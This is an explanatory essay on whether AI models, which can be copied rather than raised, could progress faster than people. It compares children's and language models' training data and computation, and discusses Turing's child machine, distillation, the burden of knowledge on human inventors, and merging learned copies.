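# Whether machines that skip childhood could progress faster than people

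## What childhood gives a person, and what it means for a machine to skip it

Every person spends about two decades learning what earlier people already knew. Children acquire language, practical skills and some of the knowledge around them, and their own children later have to start again from nearly the same place. But the owner of a trained machine can copy it, and the copy has everything the original learned without any training of its own. Some forecasters infer from this that machines will gain knowledge and ability faster than people.

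Childhood benefits the person who goes through it, and a machine that skips it has to get those benefits some other way or manage without them. The claim that such machines could progress faster than people accounts for childhood only as a delay.

### Where an adult's abilities come from

An adult's abilities come from genes, personal experience, and teaching by others. Genes can supply a good deal before any experience. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, gave Dwarkesh Patel the example of a newborn zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, 2025). Experience and teaching are both forms of learning, but they differ in where the information comes from. *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning* distinguishes individual learning, such as an animal sampling foods to find out which are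 good, from social learning, which ranges from noticing what others eat to deliberate teaching.

Teaching fits badly into the usual contrast between what is innate and what people find out for themselves. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* points out that culturally transmitted information is absent at birth, yet the individual who acquires it did not discover it. It is a kind of inherited knowledge, which a learner has because an earlier learner acquired it. People inherit this knowledge slowly, through talk, demonstration and books, whereas a machine can get it by copying a file.

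Humans take an unusually long time to become self-sufficient. Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age 7, while children in foraging societies don't do so until at least 15, according to Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*. Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy (2022), in *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood*, gathered published records on 714 young foragers from 28 societies. On average, 5-year-olds brought in about 20% as much as 20-year-olds, and 10-year-olds about 50%. Children became good at collecting fruit early, but their returns from digging tubers and hunting game kept rising into adulthood. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, hunters' overall kill rates don't peak until age 39, according to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*

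This pattern fits the idea that childhood is a long apprenticeship, but doesn't prove it. Older children are bigger and stronger as well as more knowledgeable, and the skill measure that Pretelli and colleagues used doesn't separate these effects. Some researchers think a long childhood is just a by-product of a long lifespan. If part of childhood is just waiting for a body to grow, a machine without a body loses nothing by skipping that part.

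Gopnik argues that childhood gives people a period of wide search as well as accumulated skill. She starts from the trade-off between exploring new options and exploiting known ones. Someone who always goes back to the same restaurant gets a reliable meal but never finds a better one. Similarly, a learner who makes only small improvements to a current belief can get stuck with it and miss a much better but very different one. One remedy is to search widely and almost at random at first, then narrow down. On Gopnik's account, children do the wide search while adults feed and protect them, and adults exploit the results. Chickens, by contrast, hatch with elaborate but narrow skills and mature fast.

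Her evidence that children sometimes explore more than adults is stronger than the case that childhood evolved to allow this exploration. Still, the evidence raises the concern that a copy of an adult mind would inherit what the adult knows and perhaps also the adult's tendency to explore less.

### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing compared machines with children in a 1950 paper in the journal *Mind* on whether machines can think. He first estimated the work needed to program an adult mind by hand. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace might finish in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Muggleton, in *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, takes this to suggest that Turing already thought hand-programming was the wrong method, since he knew that programmers discard much of what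 they write.

Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educating it. He wrote that an adult mind comes from its initial state at birth (roughly, its genes), its education, and its other experience. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so something like it would be easy to program. He also guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. The first guess is still disputed, and the second fits poorly with the quantities of text that current systems train on.

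Turing did not expect a good child machine at the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, change its structure and try again. He likened the machine's structure to hereditary material, the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can work out what to change.

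Turing's own trials went badly. Proudfoot's *Child machines* describes one design that began with an incomplete program. A "pain" signal cancelled tentative lines of the program, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. Turing had to work through it on paper, and he complained that the machine "learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching".

Turing also gave a reason for the slowness. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information conveyed cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing each word, and was hit for each mistake, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing proposed adding a channel for language so that the teacher could tell the machine things directly.

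A child machine of this kind still has a childhood, because someone has to educate it. Turing guessed that this would take as much work as educating a child. If the owner then copies the educated machine, no one has to repeat that work for the copies.

### How current machines learn

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs loosely modelled on brain cells and the connections between them. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight, and training adjusts these weights. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, recalled in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025) that most computer scientists once thought it was nonsense to expect a network with random starting weights to learn anything complicated. They believed that a learner needed a lot of innate structure. Such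 networks have since learned complicated things, which is some support for Turing's notebook.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The network reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Karpathy told Patel that the network picks up both knowledge and general procedures for recognising and continuing patterns, which help it with material it has never seen. The knowledge is blurry, and Karpathy called it a "hazy recollection" of the internet. Patel estimated that one version of Llama 3, a language model trained on about 15 trillion tokens, keeps only about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token it read. The model has much better access to text that a user gives it during a conversation, which is more like working memory.

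In reinforcement learning, a learner tries something, receives a reward signal that reflects whether the outcome was good or bad, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Turing's pleasure and pain signals were an early version of this. Developers of language models now usually apply reinforcement learning after pretraining, when the network is already capable enough for some of its attempts to succeed.

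Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, so it resembles teaching more than copying. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model carried a program for making its own successor. The program had the parent model generate text, then trained a child model on it. The child learned to reproduce the program almost perfectly but kept only part of its parent's knowledge. The less a text resembled what the parent would write unprompted, the more of it the child lost. Copying the parent's weights file avoids this loss.

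### Three meanings of skipping childhood

People who say that machines skip childhood may mean any of three things.

One possibility is that a single machine goes through training and all the others are copies of it. Companies deploy language models this way, training one set of weights and running it on many computers. Hinton has compared such copies to 10,000 people who all know at once whatever any one of them learns. OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가*, a Korean essay critical of Hinton, objects that this gives the wrong impression of current language models, which do nearly all their learning before release. When a chatbot seems to remember a conversation, it is usually rereading stored text, and its weights haven't changed. Hinton's comparison requires copies that pool new lessons as they work, and the essay is right that this is different from having identical copies.

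Another possibility is that a different kind of training, most obviously pretraining, takes childhood's place. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in knowledge at the start without running evolution or raising anything. But pretraining is itself very long, and a model's makers may have to repeat it for the next model. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not build GPT-4 on what GPT-3 had learned. Each major new model kept some design settings but otherwise went through the whole body of text from the beginning. Once OpenAI had trained GPT-4, it could copy the model without repeating that work.

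The third possibility is that the machine has no human teaching, either from a person in the room or from text that people wrote. Around 2013 researchers used reinforcement learning to train agents on Atari video games, where the reward came from the game. Karpathy later worked at OpenAI on an agent meant to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel that the attempt came far too early, because an agent pressing keys at random almost never earns a reward and so has nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which brings back the human teaching. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would still prefer to do without that teaching. According to a text by Karpathy that MarketNews reposted, Sutton appeals to Turing's child machine and wants a system that learns by interacting with the world, without a giant pretraining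 stage.

Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. Nobody trained GPT-4's thousands of copies separately, but nearly all of its knowledge came from human writers. An Atari agent can learn without human examples and still have to start from nothing in every new game.

### Level and rate

A copied machine starts at a high level, but whether it progresses faster than people depends on how much it gains per year after that. A model whose weights never change after release may hold more knowledge on its first day than any person will learn in a lifetime, but it gains none afterward, so a child who knows far less is progressing faster. Karpathy complained in October 2025 that the models of the time lacked continual learning, the ability to learn during use and keep what was learned: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

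The saved years alone would not produce the runaway advance that some forecasters expect. Suppose a person studies for 20 years and then works for 40. If that person could work for all 60 years, their lifetime output would rise by half. A society with a steady population would gain about the same, because its adults keep working while its children study. That gain is large, but it comes only once. For a runaway advance, machines would need a further advantage, such as far more copies than there are people, more inherited knowledge than anyone could learn in 20 years, or learning that speeds up as it goes. Turing hoped for this kind of accelerating learning, and Proudfoot quotes him on "a sort of snowball effect", in which everything the machine has learned makes the next thing easier.

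It also matters whether we are asking about one machine or a line of successors. Individual people slow down and die, yet human knowledge grows because each generation adds something before passing it on. Similarly, a line of models could advance quickly even if each model stopped improving after release. That progress would not by itself show that inheritance was responsible. GPT-4 was a clear advance on GPT-3 although it did not start from GPT-3's weights, so the improvement had to come from other things, such as the engineers' methods and computing power. The argument from skipped childhoods works only if each machine starts from what the last one learned and then adds to it.

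That argument has four premises. If any of them is false, the argument fails, though machines might still progress faster than people for another reason, such as raw speed.

1. **Knowledge can be passed on cheaply.** A successor gets most of what its predecessor learned, at a small fraction of what the first learning cost.
2. **The successor can still learn.** Starting with a great deal of knowledge does not leave it unable to take in more, or make it lose the old when it learns the new.
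3. **It starts with adequate instincts.** Before any experience of its own, it already tends to attend, act and infer in ways that make its later experience useful.
4. **It can find new knowledge at a useful rate.** Once it has everything its predecessors knew, it goes on to discover things that nobody has taught it, and does so faster than people would.

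## How much training machines need compared with a child

Copies of a trained machine skip its training, but somebody has to train the original. That training takes far more words than any child hears or reads while growing up.

### Counting the words

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put rough bounds on how much language people take in. Children in talkative surroundings hear up to about a million words a month, and children who hear little language get about a tenth of that. Someone who reads two or three books a week adds roughly 10 million words a year.

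BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, allows up to 100 million words. At Frank's rates, a 13-year-old has heard between 16 million and 160 million words, so the limit matches a child who hears a fairly large amount of speech.

An English token averages around three-quarters of a word, so the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, come to roughly 11 trillion words, or 110,000 for every word in the BabyLM budget. A child hearing a million words a month would need about 900,000 years to hear as much. The ratio depends a good deal on which person we pick:

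| Learner | Words heard or read | Llama 3's words for each of these |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year-old who hears little language | 6 million | 1,800,000 |
| 5-year-old in talkative surroundings | 60 million | 180,000 |
| BabyLM budget | 100 million | 110,000 |
| 20-year-old who heard little and doesn't read | 30 million | 370,000 |
| 20-year-old who heard a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 28,000 |

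The gap was smaller when Frank wrote. He compared people with models such as GPT-3, which trained on 500 billion tokens, and found that the models received a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language. BabyLM's organisers make a similar comparison with Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model that trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

Some of this gap is due to breadth, since a large model reads about law, medicine and programming in many languages, and no 13-year-old knows all that. But narrowing the subject matter doesn't necessarily bring the quantity down to a child's level. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained models only on material filtered to fit the American elementary-school curriculum through fifth grade. Their corpus still had 88 billion tokens, more than 600 times the BabyLM budget. They weren't looking for the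 smallest sufficient corpus, though, so a model may need less text to learn what a fifth-grader knows.

### What models learn from child-sized text

The BabyLM competition, which has run since 2023, limits training text to 100 million words in its Strict track and 10 million in its Strict-Small track. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, everyday dialogue and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may substitute other text. Since 2025 the rules have also limited repetition to the equivalent of about ten passes through the full word allowance, because children don't hear all the language of their childhood hundreds of times.

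*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 32 models submitted that year. In the Strict track, no new model beat the best baselines, which are reference models that the organisers train for comparison. The strongest baseline used GPT-BERT, the previous year's winning method, in which a network learns both to predict the next word and to fill in blanks. It averaged 63.0 points across the language tests, while the best new entry averaged 58.4. The Strict-Small winner, whose makers kept blanking out the words that were hardest for it to guess, did slightly better than its baselines, with 58.3 against 57.3.

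The average hides a large difference between grammar and other abilities. BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, and a model passes an item if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical one. Some BabyLM entries did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. On GLUE, a collection of tests of text understanding, they scored below both the Llama model and people. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a workshop paper in which models trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at recognizing when someone breaks the ordinary rules of cooperative conversation.

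The small models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. The organisers wanted to use it in their tests but had to drop the idea. They cite earlier work in which models developed the internal machinery for in-context learning only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is roughly 19 to 38 times the Strict budget. Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

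The 2026 round has only provisional results so far, and its workshop is scheduled for late October (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The standings show the same unevenness. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score in a new multilingual track was 80.75% in May. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that held the top Strict score, 59.54%, on EWoK, a test of everyday world knowledge. Guessing would give 50% on either test. The two tests may not be equally hard, but models seem to learn grammar much better than facts from a hundred million words.

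Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, used a large language model to summarise the English training text and translate it into Dutch and Chinese. Their model scored 11 points above its baseline and ranked first among multilingual entries when they submitted it. The contest limits how much text the small model reads, but it doesn't count the enormous amount the larger model read before it could write that text. Qwenfant can therefore manage with about as many words as a child gets partly because it draws on what the larger model learned from far more.

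### Why children need fewer words

Frank offers three compatible explanations for the gap. One is evolution. Babies may be born with some grasp of objects and of other people as agents, or with brains wired to form such ideas quickly. A network that starts with random weights has to learn all of this from its data, apart from what engineers build into its design. BabyLM gives this explanation some indirect support, since the most effective entries have usually changed the network's design or the task it trains on. But these changes are modest and haven't closed the gap.

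Another explanation is that children have other senses. They see the dog while someone says "dog", and they can touch it. The ratio of words leaves this out, so it overstates the difference in total experience, perhaps by a lot. However, adding pictures has not helped in BabyLM, where no submission that used paired images and text beat the organisers' baselines. Only one team entered that track in 2025, and so few entries are weak evidence. The picture data may also have been part of the problem, because teams had to use features that another network had already extracted. Captioned photographs also provide much less experience than a child gets from living with a dog.

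Frank's last explanation concerns the social side of learning. Adults simplify what they say to children and respond to what children do. Children also choose much of their own experience. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, announced a framework by Caroline Rowland and colleagues that draws together evidence on how children learn to talk. According to Technology Networks' summary, children who point, crawl or babble keep creating new chances to learn, and they adjust as they go. A model in pretraining does not choose which sentence it is trained on next.

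In 2025, BabyLM tested a small part of this idea by letting models in one track learn from a teacher model's feedback. In the winning entry, a small model completed stories and a Llama model scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model averaged 54.4 points, barely above the track's baseline of 54.1 and well below the best text-only model. Results for simplified language are also mixed. Frank mentions small models that became surprisingly competent after training on machine-written stories with a restricted vocabulary, but Edman and Fraser note that some child-directed speech makes models worse on standard tests. None of these models could decide what to find out next, so these studies leave active choice largely untested.

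Children may also have a better learning algorithm, one that gets more out of each word. A Princeton team trained models on recordings from the first 1,000 days of children's lives, according to Pplware's *Esta IA aprendeu milhares de palavras apenas a ouvir um bebé*. The first results were modest, but the models improved a great deal once the team had them replay short pieces of audio, an idea based on how human memory consolidates. They eventually recognised thousands of words. Recognising a word is much less than understanding it, but the experiment suggests that part of the gap comes from how a learner uses its data.

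Frank adds that the comparison may be unfair, because researchers often give models hard reasoning problems and give children simple tasks with plenty of support. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults have encountered far less language than models yet pass most of the tests that models pass.

### The computation in an upbringing

Training can be measured in computation, the number of arithmetic operations a learner performs, as well as in words. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used computation to forecast when someone might build transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. In her method, "biological anchors", she took the brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence, then projected when a developer could afford that amount, given cheaper hardware,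 better algorithms and rising budgets.

It isn't obvious which computation to count, and Cotra used six different answers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Her lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does as it matures, from birth to age 32. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total over 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds) is about 10²⁴. Her evolution anchor counts the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons, which comes to about 10⁴¹. That is a hundred thousand trillion times as much, and it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world those animals lived in.

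CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor as about 10²⁸, which is ten thousand times the 10²⁴ obtained by simple multiplication. It puts the requirement suggested by the brain figures at about 10²⁷ and notes that human technology is usually less efficient than its natural counterpart, which is a reason to go higher. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but defended it in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* as a way to set limits on a forecast.

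As of September 2025, Epoch's largest published estimate for training a single model was about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is 500 times the plain lifetime product but a twentieth of Cotra's adjusted median. Later models may well have used more.

The factor of 500 is uncertain because nobody knows how many operations a second would match a brain. If the right number is 10¹⁷, the model used only 5 times as much computation as a person growing up, and if it is 10¹³, the model used 50,000 times as much. At 10¹⁸, the person would have used about twice as much as the model. On these figures, the largest training runs probably involve more computation than an upbringing.

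Using 500 times as many operations doesn't mean the model learned 500 times as much, since a learner can waste operations, and a brain uses many of its own for seeing and moving. Also, 10²⁴ operations might not be enough to train a machine with human abilities. Training one with that many would require a learning method as good as the brain's, along with whatever the brain had at birth.

The gap in computation, a factor of 500, is also much smaller than the gap in words, a factor of 110,000. If both figures are right, a child performs about 200 times as much computation per word as a machine does. This estimate is rough because the two ratios come from different models and cover different ages, but it fits the idea that a child makes up for having few words partly by doing more with each. Choshen and colleagues likewise think BabyLM entries are unlikely to use more computation than a child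 has available.

### A long childhood or a substitute for evolution

These figures can be interpreted in two ways. One is that pretraining is a far longer childhood than a person's, but the machine's makers pay for it once and spread the cost over many copies. The other is that pretraining replaces both evolution and childhood, so comparing it with childhood alone makes the machine seem less efficient at learning than it is.

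In-context learning supports the second reading. Children can pick up a new game without first hearing billions of words, so a model that needs billions of tokens to gain that ability is probably acquiring something that people get largely from their genes. Yet 5 billion tokens is only one three-thousandth of Llama 3's training data. Even if the ability takes many times more tokens to become useful than to first appear, a great deal of pretraining remains, and much of it teaches vocabulary, facts and skills that people learn after birth.

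Pretraining could stand in for evolution with 5 × 10²⁶ operations rather than 10⁴¹ because it doesn't have to repeat evolution's search. It works from text by people whose brains evolution had already shaped, and it corrects the network after every batch of predictions, whereas almost the only feedback in evolution was which animals left offspring. *Bio Anchors* reports a similar view from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who criticised Cotra's method. He placed the right comparison for training somewhere between evolution, which finds good things by blind chance, and childhood, in which an intelligent learner learns as much as it can from its data.

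How fast a machine should learn after pretraining depends on whether pretraining is more like childhood or evolution. If it is just a long childhood, the machine learns slowly and may need huge amounts of data for each new subject. That would be a serious handicap in research, where a new subject doesn't yet have a trillion words written about it. If pretraining has replaced evolution, the slow part is over, and the model might learn new things about as quickly as a person does.

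One test of this, using the LittleLearner models, suggests that machines do need a long childhood. Li and colleagues tried larger networks, further training with rewards, and examples in the prompt. All of these improved the models' performance on elementary-school material, but none meaningfully improved it on more advanced material. A human fifth-grader completes sixth grade with perhaps 10 million more words. However, the largest of these models has only 5 billion weights, and much bigger ones may be better at learning what their pretraining left out.

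## Copying what one machine has learned

Once a model's owner has paid for its training, making a new copy requires only a file transfer. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes.

The first premise, that a successor can inherit knowledge with little effort, is clearly true of exact copies. It is harder to establish for a new model with a different design, or for copies that have each learned different things since they separated.

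### Words and weights

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a 2023 lecture, Hinton explains the advantage of copying by contrasting digital computers with analog machines that, like brains, make use of the quirks of their own circuits. Digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but this lets any two of them run exactly the same model. Hinton calls such a model immortal, because anyone who has kept the weights can run it again on new hardware. An analog machine could use far less power, but what it learned would work only on its own hardware. A younger machine would have to acquire that knowledge by learning to imitate the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

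Hinton estimated the difference in a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post. He said that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information (one bit answers one yes-or-no question) and that two people talking are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second, while copies of a neural network can share trillions. He concluded that machines are billions of times better at sharing information, but the abstract for his University of Bristol lecture that month, the *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, gives the figure as "millions of times". These are rough estimates, since a trillion divided by 10 is a hundred billion.

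At 10 bits a second, a person who listened for 16 hours a day for 20 years would receive about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The two-terabyte file is about 4,000 times as large, but file size is a poor measure of knowledge. If one copy learns that a bridge is closed, the lesson would fit in about a sentence, even if passing it on through the weights means sending a trillion slightly different numbers. People also learn from more than words, and the 10-bit rate leaves out a lot of what a child takes in by watching someone tie a knot. Both points reduce Hinton's ratio, but a person still can't receive an adult's whole education in half an hour.

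Hinton's copies can also pool what they learn. Suppose two copies train on different parts of the internet, and one computes that the strength of a certain connection should rise from 2.4 to 2.5. It can send that change to the other. If all the copies average their changes and apply the result, they stay identical, and each benefits from all the data they trained on.

Developers already train large models this way. They divide the text among many processors. Each processor calculates how its share should change the weights, and the processors average these changes before the next step. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. But this sharing happens almost entirely before release.

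### What people pay to catch up

The economist Benjamin Jones has tried to measure what people lose by having no such channel. *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (Jones, 2008) starts from the observation that an owner can sign over other kinds of wealth, such as a factory, but each person has to acquire knowledge slowly. Isaac Newton wrote that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants, and Jones adds that "one must first climb up their backs", which takes longer as knowledge grows.

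An inventor can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by learning a narrower subject, which makes colleagues necessary. Jones uses the microprocessor as an example of the need for colleagues. Ted Hoff had the idea and Stan Mazor helped develop it, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the historian Jones quotes, Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did.

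Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The chance that a solo inventor would switch fields from one patent to the next fell by about 6% a decade, which he took as a sign of specialisation. He used a program to look up inventors' birth dates on a public website and found unique matches for 56,281 people. Among those who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade.

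The age result is the weakest of the three. The inventors whose ages Jones found weren't a random sample, though controlling for the differences he could observe changed little. He also couldn't see patents from before 1975, so he restricted the ages to avoid mistaking an older inventor's later patent for a first one, which limited how large a rise he could find.

Jones also found that the average age at first invention was about 29 in nearly every field, although inventors might be expected to start later in fields with more accumulated knowledge. Team size varied much more, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.91 for drugs.

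He attributes this to how people choose careers. In his model, the cost of an education is (*b* × *D*)^ε, where *D* is the depth of knowledge in a field, *b* is how much of the field a person learns, and ε is a positive number that sets how quickly the cost rises. If drug research required ten more years of study than toy design for the same income, few people would choose it. Incomes adjust until the two careers are equally attractive, and people put about the same total effort into education in both. In fields where *D* is large, they keep the cost down by choosing a smaller *b*.

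Later work gives this account mixed support. The economist Matt Clancy, in *What's New Under the Sun*, describes a test by Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis that uses the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians had been far ahead in some subfields. When much of their work suddenly reached the West, it raised the burden of knowledge more in those subfields than in others, and teams there then grew faster, as Jones's account predicts.

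Christopher Esposito, a researcher at UCLA, has evidence that the burden may be smaller than Jones thought. UCLA Anderson Review's *A Case Against Experience as a Central Driver of Innovation* describes his study of more than 56,000 inventors who lost a collaborator to an early death. Those who lost a collaborator under 45 later produced 8% fewer patents than those who lost one aged 45 to 59. The difference was 13% when the two had patented together repeatedly, and it was also larger in fast-moving fields. Esposito infers that older inventors' knowledge goes out of date, so newcomers don't have to learn all of it. The difference could also arise because younger collaborators would have had more working years left, but this wouldn't obviously explain why it is larger in fast-moving fields.

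Cui, Lin, Wu and Evans followed 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*. The Jerusalem Post reports that these scholars were most likely to publish disruptive work, which replaces older ideas, early in their careers. With each additional year in research, the papers they cited were on average a month older. So a machine that copies everything an expert knows may also copy a preference for ideas that others are about to abandon.

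If Jones is even partly right, copying saves more than a one-time 20 years of study, because the study people need to reach the frontier keeps getting longer. It grows by only 0.66 years a decade, though, and specialisation may hold people back more. A single model can hold what Hoff, Mazor and Faggin each knew and copy all of it to its successors, including anything that has gone out of date.

### Dividing the cost of training among copies

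How much copying saves depends on how many copies there are and how long they run. Epoch AI's figure for training is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. We can assume that one copy of the finished model performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, which would fit a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token, at about two operations per weight, and produces 500 tokens a second.

A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy performs about 3.15 × 10²¹ operations in a year. Dividing the training total by that number gives about 160,000 copy-years, where a copy-year is one copy running for one year. If the owner runs the model for one year and then replaces it, training takes up the following share of all the computation:

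| Copies running for a year | Training's share of the total | Training cost per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99% | 160 years |
| 160,000 | 50% | 1 year |
| 1 million | 14% | 8 weeks |
| 10 million | 1.6% | 6 days |

A person who studies for 20 years and works for 40 spends a third of that time on study. The machine reaches the same proportion after about 320,000 copy-years of work. If its copies work less than that, preparation takes up a larger share of the total than it does in a human society, even though copying the model costs almost nothing. Releasing new models more often raises that share, unless each new model needs much less training than the last.

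The result depends heavily on how many operations a copy performs each second. At 10¹³, training equals 1.6 million copy-years and makes up 61% of the total even with a million copies. At 10¹⁵, training's share with a million copies falls to 1.6%. The calculation leaves out failed experiments and the people who prepare the data, and it doesn't measure how useful a year of a copy's work is.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky considers what large numbers of copies might do. His digital people are computer simulations of human minds that could be copied instantly and accurately, either by their owners or by themselves. A digital person could make hundreds of copies of itself to try different ways of solving a problem or learning a skill, then keep only the most successful copy and duplicate it. Copies could also study a question at length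 and summarise their findings for the original.

Unlike Hinton's pooling, the first of these methods doesn't combine what the copies learn. If 100 copies practise a skill and the owner keeps only the best one, whatever the other 99 learned is lost unless they pass it on. The second method saves some of it through summaries, but these are written in words, which limits how much the copies can share, just as it does for people. Karnofsky's proposals need only exact copying, so they don't depend on anyone finding a way to combine separate minds, but they use much more computation for each lesson kept.

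In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman are more concerned with what copying would do to society. They expect AI reproduction to be fast, cheap and possibly industrial, and point out that many institutions rely on human reproduction being slow. For example, if anyone could mass-produce minds that support a given cause, the rule of one person, one vote would stop working unless someone regulated their creation. They also note that a group of copies might earn its income mainly from knowledge they all carry, and that a single theft could destroy its value. They offer these ideas tentatively, and about minds that may not exist yet, so they support the first premise only by showing what follows if it is true.

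### What a new model gets from an old one

A successor often differs from the model before it. If its makers want a larger network or a different design, the old weights usually won't fit, since there may be no matching place for each number. The makers then start with new weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and have to pass on what the old model learned in some other way.

A new model inherits some things through the company's engineers, who reuse the previous model's training text and software, along with their own records of what worked. This saves a great deal of human effort, but the new network still has to learn.

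Models also help produce their successors' training text. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a corpus of about 36 trillion tokens. The team used an earlier model to extract text from documents such as PDFs, and other earlier models to write textbooks, questions and answers, and computer code. The new models had more and better text to learn from, but they still had to be trained on all of it, in a long pretraining like that of earlier models.

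Distillation transfers knowledge more directly, by training one network to match another's outputs. Hinton helped develop the method, and *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) describes how he and his colleagues tested it on pictures of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test pictures, and a smaller one that trained on its own made 146. When the smaller network also learned from the large one in this way, it made 74.

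The small network learned more from the large network's outputs than it would have from the correct answers. For each picture, the large network gave a probability to every digit, so its output for a 7 might also show how much that particular 7 looked like a 1 or a 9. The researchers then trained a small network on the large network's outputs for pictures of 7s and 8s only. After they corrected for its bias towards those two digits, it correctly identified 86.8% of the test pictures, which included all ten digits.

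The savings can also be large for language models. The Qwen team tried two ways of improving a model with 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time and raised its score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, to 67.6%. Distillation from larger models took 1,800 hours and raised the score to 74.4%. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a similar comparison on the same contest. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained instead on examples written by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model.

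These results strongly support the first premise, because the pupils learned a skill with far fewer resources than learning it by trial and error required. But in both cases the pupil had already been pretrained, and distillation didn't replace that step. Because the teachers were larger than the pupils, the results also don't show that a successor could surpass its teacher. DeepSeek's researchers thought going further would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

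Distillation also leaves things out, especially things the parent would rarely write unprompted, as in the self-replication experiment. This could matter a great deal in research, where a rare fact may be more valuable than a common one.

DeepSeek avoided much of this loss when it made R1 itself, by further training the weights of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. This is close to what the argument from skipped childhoods requires, since R1 started with everything in those weights and added to it. How many times a developer can repeat this depends on whether a network keeps its ability to learn, which is the second premise.

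### Merging what separate copies learn

If copies could learn on the job, their owner might combine what they learned. Patel put this idea to Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and later of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. Sutskever had just described his idea of a superintelligence, which would be more like a very able 15-year-old, ready to learn any job, than a finished expert.

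Patel suggested that copies of such a system could learn every job in the economy at the same time and then merge what they had learned. The merged model could do every job, which he said would in effect make it superintelligent, even if no AI had improved its software. Sutskever agreed that widespread use of such learners could bring very rapid economic growth, though he thought the speed was hard to predict. Neither explained how the merging would work. Patel said only that it seemed physically possible, given that human learners exist and computers can copy files.

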